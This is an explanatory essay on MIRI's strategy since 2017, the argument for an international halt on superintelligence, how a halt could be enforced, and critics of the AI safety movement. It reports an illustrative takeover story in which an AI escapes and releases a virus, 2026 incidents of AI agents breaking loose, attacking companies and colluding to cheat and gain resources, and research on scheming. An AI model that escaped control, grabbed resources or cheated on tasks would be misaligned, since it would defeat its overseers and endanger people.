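In 2017 MIRI's senior staff concluded that AGI might come sooner than they had thought. AI research was attracting more money and talent, and DeepMind and OpenAI had made AGI their stated goal. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had gone from losing to the weakest professional Go players to dominating the best within months, without any great conceptual advance. If existing methods could do that, AGI might need fewer new ideas than MIRI had assumed. Its researchers still thought it quite possible that AGI would not exist by 2035, but they thought an earlier arrival moderately more likely than they had a year or two before.

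MIRI therefore started a second line of research that year. The companies train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers in the direction that slightly reduces its errors. The resulting systems work, but nobody knows quite how. MIRI wanted an alternative that would be equally general but transparent from the start. It planned to hire software engineers to test ideas in code, whereas it had previously been able to use only an unusual kind of mathematician.

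Soares explained the worry about gradient descent by comparing it with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet it produced people who like ice cream and use birth control, because they want things that merely went along with spreading genes. Training an AI to do well at a task might likewise produce an AI that wants something else. The comparison shows that this can happen, but not how often it will, because developers at least try to test AIs for bad motives and retrain them, which evolution could not do.

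In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its results. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of a discovery that would be safe to share. It tracks the largest and smallest values an answer could have, so users know how wrong the answer might be, but it does not make anything faster. Probability theory, by contrast, eventually helped researchers build networks that recognise cats. Soares could not tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make. He also found that researchers who worried about helping the wrong people shied away from having ideas at all, and that they thought more freely in private.

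So MIRI did, rather late, what henryaj wishes effective altruists had done about language models. Soares acknowledged that outsiders would give less feedback, recruits would be harder to find, and donors would be less able to judge whether the work deserved their money. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the Institute's plans lacked feedback, and the new policy removed much of the feedback it still had.

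MIRI could afford this because it was growing fast. Its budget was $1.65 million in 2015 and $1.75 million in 2016. At the end of 2017 it set out to hire about ten researchers in two years. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reports three more research staff, including the programmer Edward Kmett. By the end of 2019 the research team was about to reach 20. In 2020 MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million, over four times its 2016 budget. About two-thirds of its 2020 income came from Open Philanthropy.

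### "Largely failed"

That December Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Since the work was private, outsiders could not tell either. Some researchers left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project.

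MIRI had been looking for a replacement for gradient descent. Its failure to find one is poor evidence that nobody can align an AI, because the companies might still be able to make systems trained by gradient descent safe. MIRI doubted that too, but for reasons it had held before 2020, chiefly that nobody understands what goes on inside such systems. It said the failure of its own proposals had not changed its pessimism about other people's.

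This pessimism soon became public. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke, but it said much the same as his serious writing. In June he published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe. One was that engineers normally learn from their failures, but humanity would not survive its first failure with an AI powerful enough to kill everyone.

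MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and arguing with other researchers, and did not find a plan it believed in.

### Going to the public

In its 2024 strategy, MIRI gave two reasons for changing course. It had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected. It had also become somewhat more hopeful about politics, having previously thought an international agreement so obviously difficult that even a technical solution seemed more likely.

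The hope came from how people reacted in 2023. In March Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI was surprised that people with no background in the subject often responded sensibly. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a forum by asking those present for their "p(doom)", their probability that AI leads to disaster. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended and told the senators in a written statement that humanity was "nowhere near solving" alignment and that the research might take generations.

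MIRI's researchers did not think they had generations to solve the problem. In a poll that autumn, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one researcher's forecast of 52.

MIRI wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of seemed less likely still. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI's second choice was an "off switch", the legal and technical means for governments to stop dangerous projects later if they changed their minds. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at public relations, and that experimental evidence would do more to persuade government advisers and the heads of AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum feared that MIRI would fail in politics and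 discourage people from doing technical work.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change the organisation's new top priority. In December, MIRI (2024) said that an extinction-scale catastrophe was "extremely likely" without an international effort by governments to suspend the most advanced AI research. It still supported a little alignment research. On its website, MIRI now says of its first two decades, "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency."

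The new work also needed funding. MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million, with a grant to match the first $1.6 million (MIRI, 2025).

### The argument for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on 16 September 2025. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, offered a free alternative that they had written independently of the book. The version on MIRI's website, MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), sets out the argument in these steps:

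1. AI will not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding ten times the computing power to an AI may only mean connecting more chips. A human brain, by contrast, has to fit through the birth canal.
2. A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals. Companies want AI that can carry a long and difficult task through to the end, which means finding ways round whatever gets in the way.
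3. Its goals will very probably be the wrong ones. This is where Soares's comparison with evolution comes in.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, because of the instrumental convergence that Bostrom described. It would want the resources that people need to live.
5. Governments can still prevent this, if they act forcefully enough.

There is good evidence for the first step. In Go, AI quickly went from matching the best humans to far surpassing them. The second step looks stronger than it did in 2012, when Karnofsky argued for building AI as a tool rather than an agent, because companies now sell agents. The argument depends most on the third step. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that AI would almost always end up with goals bad enough to kill humanity, rather than merely imperfect ones.

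The book also tells an illustrative story in which an AI escapes from its laboratory, runs copies of itself on unmonitored computers, and eventually releases a virus. Soares said on a podcast in 2026 that a real escape would probably go faster, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. He compared his confidence to watching somebody play chess against Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian grandmaster, when he is sure Carlsen will win but not which piece will give checkmate.

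The book also compares competing AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one before, except that the top rung kills everybody, and nobody knows which rung is the top. A company that stops climbing gives up the money and saves nobody, because its rivals carry on. That is why MIRI asks for a halt that binds all of them.

### How would anyone enforce it?

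In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. A coalition led by the United States and China would run it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft of over fifty pages as one example of such a treaty. According to the site of MIRI's governance team, the agreement would work mainly by limiting the scale of AI training and restricting some kinds of research.

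Limits on training are enforceable because large training runs need so many chips. If the limit were 10<sup>24</sup> operations and a top chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> a second, one chip would need 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years, to reach it. A thousand chips would need under twelve days. Inspectors can therefore ignore anyone with a single chip and look for large collections, which they can find by tracing chips from the few factories that make them. Hibbard had proposed in 2003 to start with the chips.

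The agreement would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, because better methods would undermine the limits on chips. If a discovery cut the computation needed for a dangerous AI by a factor of a hundred, ten chips could do in twelve days what had previously required a thousand. The research ban would be much harder to police than the limits on chips, because a warehouse full of chips uses a lot of electricity, while research can be done with a notebook. The MIRI team thought that its proposal would work technically if countries adopted it immediately, but that it might work less well as methods improved, and that the political will for it did not yet exist.

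On countries that refuse, Soares told the same podcast that he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if Canada had a real chance of building a superintelligence. He compared this with American strikes on Iran's uranium enrichment sites. With unlimited money, he said, he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling chips.

Threats of this kind are more credible against Canada than against a country with nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China could safely bomb the other's data centres. The plan therefore depends on the two strongest competitors wanting the halt, and force can only help them make other countries comply.

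### What the reviewers said

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander explained the book's tone as a bet that the public was tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a clear one. MIRI had made the same bet in its 2024 communications strategy, accepting that being blunt might lose it some invitations. The bet partly succeeded, since the book became a bestseller. But Transformer's *Book Review*, from a publication that takes the risk seriously, found the writing grating and thought the book's flaws spoiled a much-needed warning. It also thought the book should have explained that military force implicitly backs every international agreement, rather than just talking about bombing data centres.

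In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complained that roughly the first two-thirds of the book repeated a story that Yudkowsky had mostly worked out between 2005 and 2008, before modern AI. In that story, an intelligence explosion distorts whatever values the programmers tried to put in. Collier found it "utterly baffling" that the book no longer explained why to expect an explosion, since she thought everything else depended on it.

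*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that MIRI has talked about an intelligence explosion since its early days, but that the book's argument works without one. An AI that reaches superintelligence slowly, with the wrong goals, can still kill everyone, but the speed affects how likely it is to have the wrong goals. If AI improves gradually, developers see many smaller failures first and can learn from them, which somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's point about having only one try.

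In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that a reader would expect a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be full of evidence. They have a stake in the matter because they run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they open by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world. Their complaint that the theory can't be tested is fair for its last step, because nobody can observe a superintelligence in advance, and if the theory is right, nobody will be around to record the result. But the earlier steps lead to predictions that people can check, such as that AI trained to complete tasks will grab resources and get round restrictions without being asked to.

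The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a different difficulty by asking how human-like an AI's motives need to be for the AI to be safe. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists his essay among the main critiques. An AI might have strange tastes and still refuse to kill or deceive people, just as a person can be trustworthy without sharing a neighbour's idea of a good life. If that is enough, a much wider range of motives would be safe than Yudkowsky supposes. He would answer with his old objection to Asimov's laws, which applies to any refusal that is not part of what the AI really wants. Developers still cannot reliably tell whether the refusals they have trained are part of what the AI wants.

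### One year later

Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's user name) and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary with a post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. It described a year in which AI agents had learnt to do hours of programming unaided. Anthropic's Mythos model could hack as well as a national government, and the company announced a project to prevent the damage. In May agents began to break loose inside OpenAI, and in July they attacked other companies. Over the summer, groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access.

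These events support the claim that AI will seek resources and evade its makers' restrictions. They are much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction, because people discovered and stopped the attacks. Soares told the podcast that the attack by about 700 OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face had given him hope. It had demonstrated parts of his argument to the public without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm.

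Soares was not otherwise hopeful. When asked, he said it looked to him as though there was more than a 50 per cent chance that humans would be gone in ten years. The book's title makes a more extreme claim, but only about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence. If he put the chance of extinction in that case at 95 per cent, for example, his answer would imply at least a 53 per cent chance that somebody builds one within the decade. He does not think extinction is inevitable, and says he does everything he can to prevent it.

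MIRI now looks more like a campaign group than a mathematics institute. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports interviews, a Fox News segment and six new papers by the governance team. Its writers and analysts run a news service, AI StopWatch, and this autumn MIRI published a piece by Aaron Scher, endorsed by Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky. In November it launched an advertising campaign called Do Not Accept, with a film for cinemas and outdoor advertisements planned for New York. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong reader complained that the film never said what superintelligence was or why it would kill anyone, and that viewers might confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI. Another reader replied that plenty of people already distrusted the AI companies and knew the idea.

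### What changed since 2001?

In 2001 Yudkowsky had argued that regulators would get in the way of the people most likely to make AI safe, and that a ban would hand the lead to people who cared less. MIRI now asks for the strictest regulation that anyone in the field has drafted in detail. Several of his premises have changed:

| | Yudkowsky in 2001 | MIRI now |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is it to make AI safe? | Perhaps 10 per cent more work | Possibly generations of research |
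| Who will build it first? | Probably very bright people who understand the problem | Companies whose methods nobody understands well enough |
| What is the danger in waiting? | War with nanotechnology | Small beside the danger of going ahead |
| Can anyone enforce a ban? | No, because computers keep getting cheaper | Yes for now, through the supply of chips |
| How will the public react? | Badly, and governments may spoil everything | Better than MIRI expected |

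The first change matters most. Helping careful developers makes sense if safety takes only a little extra work, because they can still win the race. But if safety takes generations of work, no competitor can be careful enough to be worth supporting. By Yudkowsky's calculation about failed bans, it is then worth trying for a ban.

Many of MIRI's other views have stayed the same. It still believes that one superintelligence could decide everyone's fate, that being intelligent does not give an AI good aims, and that nobody can safely restrain an AI with the wrong aims. It still thinks a ban that leaves some countries out would fail, which is why it now wants one that covers them all. It also still wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and wrote in its 2024 strategy that never doing so would be an enormous tragedy.

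Soares and Yudkowsky think people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment. They would rather have scientists find ways to make people more intelligent, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave the problem to those people. But one commenter on the strategy pointed out that copying minds seems to be many decades away. The halt would have to last that long, and during that time a hacker working in a basement, the kind of person Yudkowsky worried about in 2001, could break it.

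## What do scholars and critics say about how the movement framed its goals?

Critics who directly challenged Yudkowsky and MIRI, such as Hanson and Karnofsky, mostly disputed their forecasts or plans. Other scholars have asked why the safety movement made preventing extinction its goal, who paid for its work, and whom it left out. These scholars' criticisms could all be right without the danger being any smaller, because people with bad motives or odd beliefs can still have a good argument. But few outsiders can check every step of the case for AI risk, so they have to trust someone's judgement on parts of it, and it matters to them whether the people making the case are biased.

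### Extinction and present harms

Researchers in AI ethics study the harm done to people by existing systems, such as a health-care program that referred too few Black patients. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes how ProPublica journalists encouraged this work by exposing racial inequalities in the use of software for pretrial detention decisions. The paper identifies inequality as the central worry of research on fair machine learning, and extinction as the central worry of AI safety.

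Many people in AI ethics think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The editors of *Nature* agreed in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Some safety advocates have made this complaint easy to believe. When an interviewer asked FLI's Max Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, the other issues "cease to even matter". This is true, but it's a poor reason to neglect those issues now, because if the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that people will go on living with the surveillance.

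In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the complaint into two steps. The first is that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first step. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. They add that extra money could pay for work on both present harms and extinction risks.

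Uuk works for FLI, so he has a stake in the answer. The argument about ChatGPT is convincing, but fear had attracted some investment earlier, since Musk helped fund OpenAI partly because he was afraid of DeepMind.

In three online experiments, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people. Some headlines described AI as a catastrophic risk, while others described its immediate harms or its benefits. Respondents were much more concerned about the immediate harms, and the headlines about catastrophe did not distract them from those harms. This is good evidence about newspaper readers, but weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have to choose how to spend limited time and money.

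Conference papers give some idea of what researchers have chosen. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics:

| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
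| Relies on automated measurements | 94% | 69% |
| Includes a study of people | 1% | 11% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 5% |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, although the number of ethics papers had nearly quadrupled and their share of all papers had stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent. These totals show no sign that safety research took people or money from ethics.

More seriously, none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract, and only eight mentioned race. This partly reflects how Silva and Oduro defined their categories. They usually counted work on social bias as ethics, and did not count catastrophic risk on its own as harm to people. But they also found papers showing that filters for toxic language, a safety measure, can harm speakers of African American English. Those papers appeared as ethics research, so the people who build such filters may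 never see them.

Hardly any of the safety papers were about catastrophe either. Only 28 dealt mainly with AI that schemes, methods of controlling such AI, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons. Nearly three-quarters were about understanding what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave well. Such work may help prevent a catastrophe, and much safety research never goes to a conference. Still, most of the work published as safety research concerns models that people already use.

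### Do the two fields work together?

The best measurement of the split between safety and ethics research comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, December 2025). Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed according to the terms in that author's papers, and mapped who had written with whom, including only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

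On this map, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors, where each step joins two people who have written a paper together. Five steps or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. The two fields are therefore further apart than chance would make them, though not enormously.

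Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between safety and ethics depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure is still 86.4 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so it mostly reflects how co-authorship works, with a few prolific people connecting everyone else. Just over half of the authors on the map count as mixed, which suggests that the two fields are not sharply separated.

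Safety researchers and engineers complain in turn that a call for "justice" may not tell anyone what to change in a model. Yet the two fields share several problems, such as how to find out why a model gave a particular answer and how to enable people to supervise it. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), researchers in the two fields variously attack each other, ignore each other, work in parallel but separately, or try to connect the fields.

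### The founders' ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile Torres criticise the movement more harshly, arguing that the goal of building AGI, including "safe" AGI, comes from a bundle of ideologies with roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They published the argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, and Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents it on a page called *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

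TESCREAL is an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres explains in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, and that cosmism adds the colonisation and re-engineering of space. Rationalism, as the term is used on LessWrong, is the effort to think as rationally as possible. Longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future.

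Torres, a former longtermist, calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle. Eugenicists developed transhumanism in the early twentieth century, and its later followers hoped to use genetic engineering and other technologies to do what selective breeding could not.

The history fits the Singularity Institute quite well. Its founders met through the Extropians' mailing list, it took its name from the Singularity, and transhumanists gave it much of its early money. Soares and Yudkowsky still want science to make people more intelligent before anyone attempts alignment. Torres also points out that Bostrom first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms. The usual definition includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a society that lived contentedly for a million years without enhancing anybody might count as a catastrophe. Many people would disagree with that, though almost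 everyone would consider human extinction a catastrophe.

The charge of eugenics fits the Institute's proposals much less well. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI was not to alter anyone against their will, and CEV was to draw on the wishes of all living humans, not just the clever ones, though it does idealise cleverness by relying on what people would want if they "thought faster". The Institute also did not rest its case on longtermism. Gebru recalls hearing, more than ten years before the event, that preventing even a minute chance of extinction by AI should come first because so many people might live in the future, but the Institute's leaders rejected that kind of reasoning in 2012.

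Today's safety advocates fit Gebru and Torres's description even less well. Supporters of FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration range from Glenn Beck to Ralph Nader, and Senator Bernie Sanders met Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI's offices in February 2026. Beck, Nader and Sanders aren't known for wanting to re-engineer the cosmos. Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that latecomers don't change where an idea came from. But if people can accept the aim while rejecting the philosophy behind it, objections to that philosophy aren't enough to discredit the aim.

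In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan argues that the “TESCREAL” label is useful for tracing who influenced whom but bad at predicting what people will do. Torres applies it both to "doomers" such as Yudkowsky and to people who want to speed AI up. By Torres's account, the two groups share much the same vision of utopia and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. The ideology therefore doesn't determine whether someone will build AGI or campaign to ban it.

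Gebru and Torres's best argument does not depend on anyone's motives. According to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. This is close to MIRI's view that nobody can do a trial run of a superintelligence. The two sides agree on little else, but both see this as a reason to question whether anyone should build such a system.

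*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading arguments for existential risk from AI without discussing the movement's history. It points out that many longtermists consider AI the greatest existential risk of this century, so if the arguments about AI are weak, the case for putting the distant future ahead of poverty or global health is weaker too. Concern about AI depends less on longtermism, because if AI might kill everyone within ten years, people have reason enough to care about it for their own sake.

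### Who decides what counts as knowledge?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the movement as sociologists study a scientific field. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums and careers advice, its forecasts of AI progress, its research papers, and its prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, in which researchers observe a group's everyday practices.

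Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models to reduce the risk from AI, and reads safety papers on the forums in her spare time. At each stage, she judges her moral aims by research from the community that gave her those aims. Others like her take the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. The community also had help from a fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire, which paid for many of its projects in 2022 before his exchange went bankrupt.

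None of this shows that the community's beliefs are false, since physicists also learn from one another, share a jargon and compete for prizes. The problem would be a lack of outsiders with the standing and information to correct a shared mistake.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives reasons to worry that the field is too closed. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Researchers and grant-makers share offices, friends and sometimes homes. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong rather than submit to peer review, which they consider too slow. To join the more selective Alignment Forum, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough.

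The article's best example concerns "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims. In 2025 researchers compared work on scheming with attempts fifty years earlier to teach apes language, when scientists read too much into the apes' behaviour because they badly wanted to see language. They noted that most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected AGI soon. This was a fair warning about interpreting an AI's behaviour in a laboratory. It applies less to the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked other companies, because even people who doubt that AIs scheme can recognise a break-in.

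A reader replied at Transformer that most graduates of MATS, a leading training programme for safety researchers, do publish at the main conferences. The reader added that the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, had worked closely with proponents of the rival view that AI is a normal technology. Transformer published the complaint about insularity even though Coefficient Giving is also its main funder. But a donor may tolerate such a complaint more easily than a claim that its whole programme is a mistake.

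Other scholars think a different small group has the real power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors of the *First Monday* issue that carried both the Ahmed and the Gebru and Torres papers. The editors wrote that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what mainstream computer science can publish. The figures from Silva and Oduro support this only in part. About two-thirds of ethics papers appeared at mainstream conferences, so those conferences do accept work on the subject. But the four machine-learning conferences, which published more than three-quarters of all the papers studied, carried only 30 of the 254 papers focused on race.

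*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials and let outsiders challenge their claims. MIRI's 2018 decision to keep most of its results private would have been very hard to reconcile with such a code.

### Is the fear a form of marketing?

Some critics think AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Gebru has called the talk a diversion by the same people who put large sums into AI companies. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how companies and investors present building AGI as a moral duty. Some say they must build it to protect the world from its dangers. The investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses such fears, says slowing AI down would be "a form of murder" because AI could save lives.

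Companies did not invent the fear. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that "the catastrophe" of machines dominating people was coming nearer as machines improved, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. I. J. Good had raised the possibility of extermination a year earlier. Yudkowsky was writing about unfriendly AI nine years before DeepMind existed, when there was nothing to sell.

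This refutes the claim that the fear began as marketing, but companies can still exploit the fear. Transformer calls one version of this "safety-washing", in which a company warns that AI could be catastrophic, then says it must hurry to build good AI before somebody worse builds bad AI.

A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff there found it much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. OpenAI would have had little reason to do this if fear were simply good for business. Perhaps a vague warning about the future makes a company look important, while a specific fault in its current model makes it look careless. Either way, the company's motive is not evidence of how large the danger is.

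### What the movement says against itself

Safety researchers have made several of these criticisms themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what big mistakes their community had made. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, their main complaints were that the community argued too theoretically and was too insular. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said outsiders could not easily tell the movement's stated motives from a desire for power. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something was going wrong.

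The movement also deliberately kept the public out. For years its members preferred to talk to researchers, executives and officials, partly because they feared that publicity would set off a race. They may have been right, since *Superintelligence* helped to inspire OpenAI. But the policy left them with few allies. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, nearly all of them white and most of them men.

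In April somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction by AI. Transformer suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because the movement had warned of the danger before it gave frightened people anything useful to do. One attack is weak evidence for this. The campaign group PauseAI, whose online forum the arrested man had used, condemned the violence. Climate activists have also warned of disaster for decades without inspiring many attacks on oil executives.

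Members now disagree about whether to campaign on present harms as well. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants an alliance with people who are angry about lost jobs, surveillance and data centres. He thinks Congress will otherwise write its laws without considering extinction. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such an alliance would drop the issue of extinction as soon as it became inconvenient. Leicht's fear is reasonable, because a town can block a data centre without making superintelligence any less likely. But in a 2025 poll, extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group, so a campaign only about extinction would start with few voters behind it.

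## How have companies and governments received the mission as competition has grown?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio founded, quotes the letter's description of companies "locked in an out-of-control race". According to FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause covered a very small pool of systems and would not have affected most AI research or any product already on sale.

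No company paused in response to the pause letter. Six months later, Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, because their executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". Politicians did more than the companies. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), notes that the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. FLI credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. The letter probably helped, but ChatGPT had already made AI front-page news, and politicians would have had to address it anyway.

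In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. The statement was much easier to sign because it committed them to a belief about the danger but not to any action, so they could keep training bigger models.

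That doesn't make them insincere. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort over AI. The governments that cooperated were also building nuclear weapons at the time. The statement also achieved its stated purpose of letting experts know how many of their colleagues shared their fears. After May 2023 it was hard to dismiss the fear of extinction as one held only by people on LessWrong.

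In October 2025 FLI organised another statement, this time calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day, including Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. The total soon passed 50,000, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

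Unlike a six-month pause, this ban had no end date. It would last until somebody decided that both conditions had been met, and the signatories did not say who that would be. The ban would also give the public a veto, because FLI proposed asking people directly before anyone built the machine. Yudkowsky had wanted in 2001 to leave the matter to the brightest researchers, and in 2004 he planned to have a machine work out everyone's idealised wishes.

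### Safety promises under competition

By 2025 the leading companies had written rules about when they would hold back their models, and some of these rules made allowances for competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

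Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception in 2025, and the company promised to press the American government for regulation if it ever used the exception. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its central pledge not to train a more dangerous model unless adequate safeguards were ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while its competitors raced ahead.

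The reasoning behind these exceptions is that a company's restraint achieves little once a rival has released something just as dangerous. This is fairly convincing for misuse, because if a terrorist can already get instructions for a biological weapon from one chatbot, a second that gives the same instructions adds little danger.

But it is a bad argument about AI that escapes its makers' control, because one company's accident does not make another's less likely. Suppose each badly guarded AI has a 2 per cent chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The first raises the risk from zero to 2 per cent, and the second raises it to 3.96 per cent, nearly as large an increase. The exceptions are therefore hardest to justify for the kind of accident that most worried the early safety groups.

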